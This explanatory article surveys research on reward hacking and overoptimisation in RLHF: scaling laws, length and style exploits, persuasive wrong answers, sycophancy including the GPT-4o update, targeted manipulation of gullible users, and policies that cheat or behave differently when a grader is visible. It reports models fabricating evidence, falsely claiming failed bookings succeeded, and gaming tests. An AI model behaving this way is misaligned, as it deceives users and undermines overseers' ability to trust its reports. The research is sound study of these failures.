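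The decline is slower in the formula for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses all its gain at exactly twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of 2.7 and loses all its gain at 7.4. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

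Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also worked out what their formula implies for retraining the reward model during policy training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gain increases by βd log k. In the last example, splitting the distance of 2.7 into two rounds would raise the gain from 1.4 to 2.3. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

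The team chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The experiment's main weakness is that it treats the gold model's scores as the truth by definition. The curves therefore record the harm from a proxy mispredicting those scores, but not any additional harm from mistaken human labels.

These were GPT-3 models, and later work has tested the pattern on others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. In 2026, Ono and colleagues reused the gold-model design to test a defence against reward hacking on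 Pythia and Qwen2.5, two families of open models. Their method beat ordinary training on the gold score in most settings, which suggests that ordinary training still loses quality to reward hacking. The coefficients from 2022 probably don't carry over to current models.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the errors

A KL penalty should discourage exploits, because it penalizes the policy for writing answers that the starting model seldom wrote. Whether it does depends on how quickly reward errors become less likely as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Financial returns are an example, because extreme gains and losses are rare but not negligible.

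Suppose ordinary answers score about 0. A policy can raise its average reward by 1 if it writes an answer that scores t once in every t answers. If the starting model wrote such answers with a much smaller probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

(1/t) · log((1/t) / q)

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = e^(−t).

| Score of the extreme answer | How often the policy writes it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
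|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy pays less and less for the same gain by using rarer and more extreme answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this holds in general. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, this policy is no better than the starting model, since it writes ordinary answers nearly all the time. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

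They also prove that weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit.

The theorem for heavy tails shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move the policy far from the starting model than to find one that relies on rare, extremely high rewards. A bounded reward, such as PAR's, rules out the problem. But where the true value of an outcome can be extreme, as in stock trading, a cap would teach the policy to ignore huge gains and losses.

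The team then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

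These tests examined reward models without training a policy, and they could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also do not explain the declines seen in the 2022 experiments, because light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have produced them. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on quality, as in the example with the trick answers. If the trick had been independent of quality, some trick answers would also have been excellent, and enough selection would have found them. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

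### Length, style and stock phrases

Researchers have measured length more carefully than any other exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train policies based on LLaMA 7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with preferences that a language model generated. Answers became longer on all three datasets.

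To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the team grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the trained policy with the starting model within each group. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI's models, compared answers from both kinds of policy with the starting model's answers.

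| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Training with a reward that could not distinguish sense from nonsense also worked about as well as training with a learned reward model on every dataset.

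The simulated annotators' liking for long answers doesn't explain all the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length reward averaged only 118 tokens. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%, so training on length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, leaving more descriptive writing as the easiest way to lengthen answers. Without the penalty, the trained policy's win rate fell to 53%.

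The study shows that a trained policy exploited length, but not that its answers became worse. The simulated annotators still preferred them to the starting model's answers. But the results undermine the idea that a higher score shows the policy has learned what people value.

Correcting for length does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation. The 2024 work on DPO-like methods added a length correction to the training objective, but win rates still fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, perhaps even more than without the correction. This is probably because a policy that can no longer exploit length can exploit another shortcut. Smaller models also relied more on length than larger ones.

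Trained policies have learned other shortcuts, such as the stock openings and overused lists described earlier. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also lists markdown formatting, emojis and particular short phrases, although these examples come from earlier studies rather than new measurements. A person who reads a few dozen answers in a row would notice most of these habits, but arguments that are wrong but convincing are harder to spot.

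### Answers that persuade without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on a learned reward makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the team could check whether the answers people approved were right.

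The experiments used three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, checked whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the student programmers in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

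In the main study, 35 readers had three minutes per question and ten students had ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
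|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

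The trained policy made up evidence that sounded relevant, whereas the original policy's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsense. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them gave up reading the code and relied on tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried. As a check, the team trained other policies on actual correctness, and those misled people far less often.

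Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary RLHF, with nothing designed to encourage deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The policy saw fewer than 500 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

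Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They blame the original result entirely on the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would still have been misled. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has tested it.

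The original team's reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage deliberately because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point is a reasonable description of raters, but the original paper did not mention either restriction, so readers could not have known how little information the reward model had.

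The reading experiments are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, though they are better evidence about the effects of missing context. A reward model without access to the facts can only reward how an answer sounds, and a policy that also lacks them has little else to improve. Once both had the full passage, answering correctly became the easier way to get reward.

### Newer reward models, written judges and rubrics

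Training against scalar reward models has harmed more recent policies too. In the tests of PAR, for example, Llama 3.1 8B became worse under GRPO while its score kept rising. Huang and colleagues blame the use of a fixed reward model while the policy changes. When they let the reward model read the policy's internal states and kept updating it, win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary training. That fits their explanation, but giving the reward model more information and more training might have helped even if that explanation is wrong. They also noticed that late in training, when the policy's answers had become alike, the reward model gave the answers in a group nearly identical scores, which is when GRPO's division by the standard deviation is riskiest.

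A recent survey covers a wider range of rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking to compression: any practical reward reduces many qualities to a few numbers, so very different answers can earn the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may be indistinguishable to a judge that looks only at the final result. They sort exploits into four levels:

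- Surface features, such as length, formatting and politeness.
- Shortcuts in the reasoning, such as a guessed answer with an invented derivation.
- Weaknesses of the evaluator, such as hiding errors where a judge won't look.
- The environment, such as rewriting the tests that check a program.

The survey places written judges and rubric grading at the third level, along with trained reward models. This classification shows where to expect problems but doesn't measure how often they occur. Wang and colleagues also argue that reward hacking gets worse as policies become more capable. In the 2022 experiments, however, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Both policies were weak by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

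Much of the evidence against written judges, including the verdicts that Tripathi and colleagues flipped, comes from probing the judges rather than from training policies against them. In their shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues did train policies on a language model's verdicts, and customers ended up worse off. The judge could not check the chatbot's claims when it gave its verdict, just as the reward models in the reading task could not check an argument against the passage.

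There is less direct evidence on rubrics. The closest case here is the programming reward, which works like a rubric with two criteria, both objective and marked without error. The policy still learned to meet them without solving the problem, because a program can pass two easy tests and fail the other thirty or so. Adding criteria would prevent some of these failures, but only where the judge can tell whether an answer meets them. Under a criterion such as "supports its answer with evidence", a judge without the passage would probably have given full marks to the invented statistics that convinced one of Wen and colleagues' readers.

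## How policies exploit the context that decides their reward

The reward models in the reading experiments would have judged better with more context. But a policy usually sees the same context as the reward model and can learn which parts of it raise the score. The simplest example is a user's stated opinion. A good recipe leaves out meat if the user says they are vegetarian, because that changes what they need. But a good answer still names Canberra as Australia's capital when the user says it is Sydney. If raters reward agreement in both cases, the reward model learns to do so too, and the policy learns sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear to win their approval.

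### Raters who reward agreement

Several researchers had already suspected that human feedback causes sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in preference data. They first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

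To find out whether raters encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and whether they matched the user's views. The team then predicted the raters' choices with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i)

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if it has less and 0 if the answers don't differ. α_i is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

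No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of that size. If agreeing raises the chance from 50% to 56%, the reward difference is log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With β at 0.1, a policy that initially agreed and disagreed equally often would end up agreeing about 11 times as often as it disagreed. The reward for truthfulness would favor disagreeing whenever the user was wrong.

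Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy's feedback became more biased towards the user's tastes, and the policy more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model reduced how often the mistake was repeated. The policy was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think the earlier stages of training contributed too.

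The team also wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They probably missed the errors rather than enjoyed the agreement, because they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no internet access. Better fact-checking would help raters catch such errors, but it wouldn't stop them from favoring responses that repeat their own views.

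The team prefixed the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. Dependence on context can therefore help counter an exploit as well as enable it, provided the developer controls the reward model's input.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

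According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

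For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on user ratings. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, flattery changes the total by −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6, so training discourages it. If the primary reward's weight falls to 70%, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, so training encourages flattery even though neither reward has become less accurate.

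OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a policy trained to earn those ratings would tend to do well in the trial whether or not its advice had improved.

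OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the changes, so it isn't clear how much the user ratings contributed. The company also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally does this. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

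### Measurements from 2026

The case against raters looks weaker after later work than it did in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues had included truthfulness as a separate feature, but their formula gave agreement the same weight whether the user was right or wrong. Some of the preference for agreement they measured may therefore have come from raters sensibly choosing answers that agreed with a correct user.

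Researchers also measure several different things under the name of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three of them through the stages of training:

- Regressive sycophancy, which is changing a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects.
- Repeating the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy.
- Social sycophancy, which is protecting the user's self-image too much.

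Regressive sycophancy should be measured alongside how often the model accepts valid corrections. A model that never changed its answers would have no regressive sycophancy, but it would also reject every valid correction. Training can push a model towards this. Abbasloo and Cheng trained a model to revise its answers, and it became more resistant to changing them.

Sycophancy scores also depend on how the test is worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. It also cites evidence that scores change substantially if the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. *SWAY* (2026) measured this effect with personal disputes in which a model has to decide who was in the wrong. When a firmly committed user put their view as an instruction, a version of Claude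 Opus had a sycophancy score of 0.505, compared with 0.003 when the user put it as a question. A test that used only questions would therefore have found almost no sycophancy in that model. A Mistral model scored 0.637 with instructions and 0.563 with questions.

### Learning which users to manipulate

The policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But when users rate the answers, their messages are part of the policy's input, so it can learn a different trick for each kind of person.

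Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a policy trains on such ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, a model already trained to be safe. In each round, the policy talked to simulated users and another language model rated their satisfaction. The team then used KTO to train the policy on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and started the next round with the updated policy.

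In the first of four settings, users wanted support for a harmful habit. In the second, they were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the third, they asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. At first, every user gave ratings that the policy could exploit. Within a few rounds, the policy was encouraging harmful habits, leaving out risks, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after the same training.

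Not every user rewards bad advice, so the team repeated the experiment on harmful habits with a mixture of users. A short description of each user implied either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their habits. Even when they were just 2% of users, the policy learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

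To see why such a small group matters, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement +1 and caution −1, and everyone else does the reverse.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Cautions everyone | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 1.00 |

The majority's ratings would train the policy to behave honestly with everyone if it couldn't tell users apart, but they don't affect how it treats the susceptible 2% once it can identify them. The user descriptions made these users easy to identify, though the policy still learned to target them when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

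Tests that average over many prompts also miss the harm when a policy targets only certain users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained policy scored about the same as the original model on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. None of these tests included the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety data into every round. Harmful behaviour hardly fell, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total. But the policy's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

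The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tested four versions: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that trained the policy against harmful conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from lying about success, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini often did not label as harmful. In the tasks on harmful habits and politics, filtering removed much of the harmful material, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

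Language models simulated all the users and their ratings, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The team describes one setting, in which users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience, as unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often real users would reward manipulation, but they do show that a developer can't rely on most users being sensible to prevent it. A personalised reward model could create the same problem even without thumbs-up ratings, because the policy can learn from it which kind of person it has to please.

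### When a policy can change what people want

In those experiments, each user's weaknesses were set before the conversation began. A policy that talks to the same person for months might also change what that person likes, and then earn a higher reward for satisfying the new preference.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the usual theory of reinforcement learning to cover this. They write a person's reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where the system's action a moves the situation from s to s′. The symbol θ stands for everything about the person that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change θ as well as the situation:

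T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of reaching situation s′ and state of mind θ′. An ordinary reward gives each action one value, but here the same action can have a different value for each θ, so the developer has to decide which θ to use when evaluating it.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and values each showing at −100. But the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals for three showings are as follows.

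| Preferences used to judge each step | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Show them |

The result of using Bob's initial preferences, which seems safest, depends on what he believes when he starts using the system. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, then by that standard the system should keep him one, and change his mind back if he later stops believing. Retraining the reward model periodically wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob would express the same preferences that the system had maintained.

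Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last row, since raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. The comparison is loose, because a paid rater spends a few minutes with an answer and is unlikely to change their outlook. It applies better to a chatbot that learns from regular users.

It also applies to feedback given in hindsight. In the television shop, hindsight helped because the customer could discover that the set lacked 8K. But suppose the chatbot had persuaded a customer who had never cared about resolution that they needed 8K. That customer would be delighted with an expensive 8K set, so a reward based on their satisfaction afterwards would reward the persuasion. Checking the purchase against the needs they stated beforehand would avoid this problem.

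Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. Influencing Bob reduces the reward by 100 at first and becomes worthwhile only from the third step, so a system that considers one or two steps has no reason to do it. Clickbait brings clicks at once but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead avoids it. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should therefore help against flattery that people soon tire of, but it could make matters worse where the flattery changes what satisfies them.

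The team compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious ones accepts a policy only if the person would be at least as well off as with no system at all, judged by every state of mind they could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by a person in state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. For Bob, only π_noop passes the test, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theory. A tutor or a therapist could easily fail it too, since some possible version of the client may object to any change. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help one another acceptably without settling whose preferences should count, and the researchers hope AI systems can too.

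### Policies that learn they are being graded

A policy can also learn to recognise when it is being graded. The evidence comes mainly from coding and other tasks where a program checks the result. Flattery doesn't work on such a program because it isn't a model of human preferences, but a policy can look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that small shortcuts can teach a policy to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. They say this habit can then spread into worse behaviour, such as the policy hiding its intentions or pretending to share its developers' aims, and can survive later safety training.

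An August 2026 Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues found that cheating spread less widely to other behavior, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The researchers trained a version of Claude Opus on the most badly flawed training tasks they could find. It cheated eagerly on graded tasks, but on tests that involved no hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

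One of their tests recreated the conditions of a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astral Codex Ten describes the break-in as the correct response to that particular cybersecurity test, but says it would not help with most other tasks.

The blog's summary of the Anthropic study gives no failure rates, and it describes the instruction and the visible grader together, so it's hard to say which mattered more. If the result holds generally, the bad behaviour depends on a cue in the context, much like the manipulation of susceptible users, and a safety test without that cue would miss it.

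*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The study was motivated by models that behave correctly for the wrong reason, such as a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect had always been there. The researchers train a model on invented documents that plant a belief about what the grader rewards or about what someone else, such as the user, wants. They then measure which belief changes the model's behaviour more.

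The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied this to two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, before and after training that encouraged reward hacking. After the training, both models generally gave more weight to what the grader supposedly wanted. Developers might use the measurement as an early warning during training, but the researchers say this needs further testing.

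How a task presents misbehaviour also seems to affect how far it spreads. Astral Codex Ten recounts an earlier study by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the user asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. The blog suggests that the Anthropic model's cheating may have had a similarly innocent explanation, as a way to pass its training rather than a sign of bad character.

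Teaching a model in advance that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour seems to work less well than attaching an explanation to the task itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking this way, then rewarded it for passing tests on 103 coding problems. The tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat. The studies of these two approaches used different models and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

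It is uncertain how much of this applies to reward models trained on human judgments. Astral Codex Ten reports a distinction made by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. As the blog understands him, a policy can hack an automated grader outright but can only flatter or massage one that applies a loose rubric, and it treats people more like the second kind. The blogger Nostalgebraist makes a different distinction. He thinks quick habits, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate schemes to beat a grader stay confined to graded tasks. He bases this on his daily work with two recent models, which had never tried to hack anything in that work despite many reports that they cheated on benchmarks.

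Both views suggest that sycophancy will be harder to confine than cheating on tests. A coding task with a visible test suite looks different from a chat with a user, so a policy can learn to behave differently in each. When a reward model scores the responses, the training prompts are mostly ordinary requests, with nothing to distinguish them from those real users will send. A developer could accidentally add a distinguishing cue by putting the rubric or a remark about scoring in the policy's prompt. The policy might then learn to follow the rubric only when that cue is present.

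## Training a reward model to ignore what should not matter

If a reward model gives higher scores for bold type or a confident tone, a policy can use them to raise its score on every prompt. Researchers call a feature an artifact if it affects the score regardless of the prompt. A developer who knows about an artifact can target it, for example with a penalty on length. Artifacts that nobody has noticed are harder to remove, because the labels record which answer won but not the reason.

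### Showing answers with the wrong prompt

AttnRM makes a reward model use the prompt by changing its attention. Robust reward model training (RRM) changes the training data instead. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a diagram of what causes a rater's choice, C. The prompt and the two answers determine S, how much better one answer meets the request than the other. The answers alone determine A, the difference between them in artifacts such as length or bold type. S influences C, and A may also influence it. A good reward model would behave as if A had no influence.

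Ordinary preference data may be unable to settle this. Suppose choices follow

P(first answer preferred) = σ(b_S · S + b_A · A)

and the better answer always has correspondingly more bold type, so that A = S. Weights of b_S = 2 and b_A = 0 then give exactly the same predictions as weights of 0 and 2, although the second model ignores the request entirely. Real correlations are weaker, but a model can still profit from them. If 80% of winning answers are longer, it can reach 80% accuracy by counting words.

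Both answers in an ordinary pair respond to the same prompt, so the reward model never sees a well-formatted answer to the wrong question. RRM builds such examples from the existing data. It shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each example two random partners, and then pairs up the six answers in every possible way under the first example's prompt. The labels follow three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original winner wins.
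- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it originally lost.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

Suppose the first prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa in bold, and the losing answer names Jacob Zuma in plain type. A partner example asks how long to boil an egg. Its winning answer is "Eight minutes" in bold, and its losing answer is "Until it's done" in plain type.

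| Pair shown with the South Africa prompt | Label | Result for bold type |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyril Ramaphosa** / Jacob Zuma | Ramaphosa wins | Win |
| **Cyril Ramaphosa** / Until it's done | Ramaphosa wins | Win |
| Jacob Zuma / **Eight minutes** | Zuma wins | Loss |
| **Eight minutes** / Until it's done | Tie | Tie |

If the third example also has a bold winner and a plain loser, the six answers make 15 pairs, of which 14 are new. Nine of the 15 compare a bold answer with a plain one. Bold wins three of these, loses two and ties four, whereas it won every time in the original data. Bold wins as often as it loses in the new pairs, so its remaining advantage comes from the original pair.

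Most of the new examples are too easy to teach a model much. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on half of the new examples and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs gave 2.4 million pairs. The reward model was a pairwise model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and they used it to choose the pairs for training a policy with DPO. RewardBench, in the table, is a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The win rates are against GPT-4.

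| | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, easy chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy's length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Policy's raw win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Policy's average answer, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

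These results are from 2024, and current models would start from a different level. The raw win rate rose by only about two points, so the policy's answers mainly became much shorter without losing their appeal. ODIN, which targets length alone, reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% and a slightly higher MT-Bench score than RRM. The ties also contributed little, since without them the win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score was again slightly higher.

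Another experiment is better evidence that RRM can learn to discount an artifact its training doesn't specifically target. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers before training. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's answers at random and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

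### What the swapped prompts cannot tell apart

RRM's labels treat any quality that does not depend on the prompt as irrelevant, but people want some qualities in every answer, such as not insulting the user and not inventing sources. If two off-topic answers are identical except that one contains an insult, RRM labels them a tie. It also ranks a harmful answer on the right topic above a harmless one on the wrong topic.

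We can test whether such a quality survives by replacing bold type in the example with honesty, so that the three original winners are honest and the three losers cite invented sources. If the model gives one bonus for being on topic and another for honesty, the on-topic bonus explains every comparison between an on-topic answer and an off-topic one. The honesty bonus then depends on the remaining five pairs, one win and four ties, which a bonus of 0.41 fits best. With that bonus, the model would predict that an honest answer beats an equally relevant dishonest one only 60% of the time, although the raters chose the honest answer every time.

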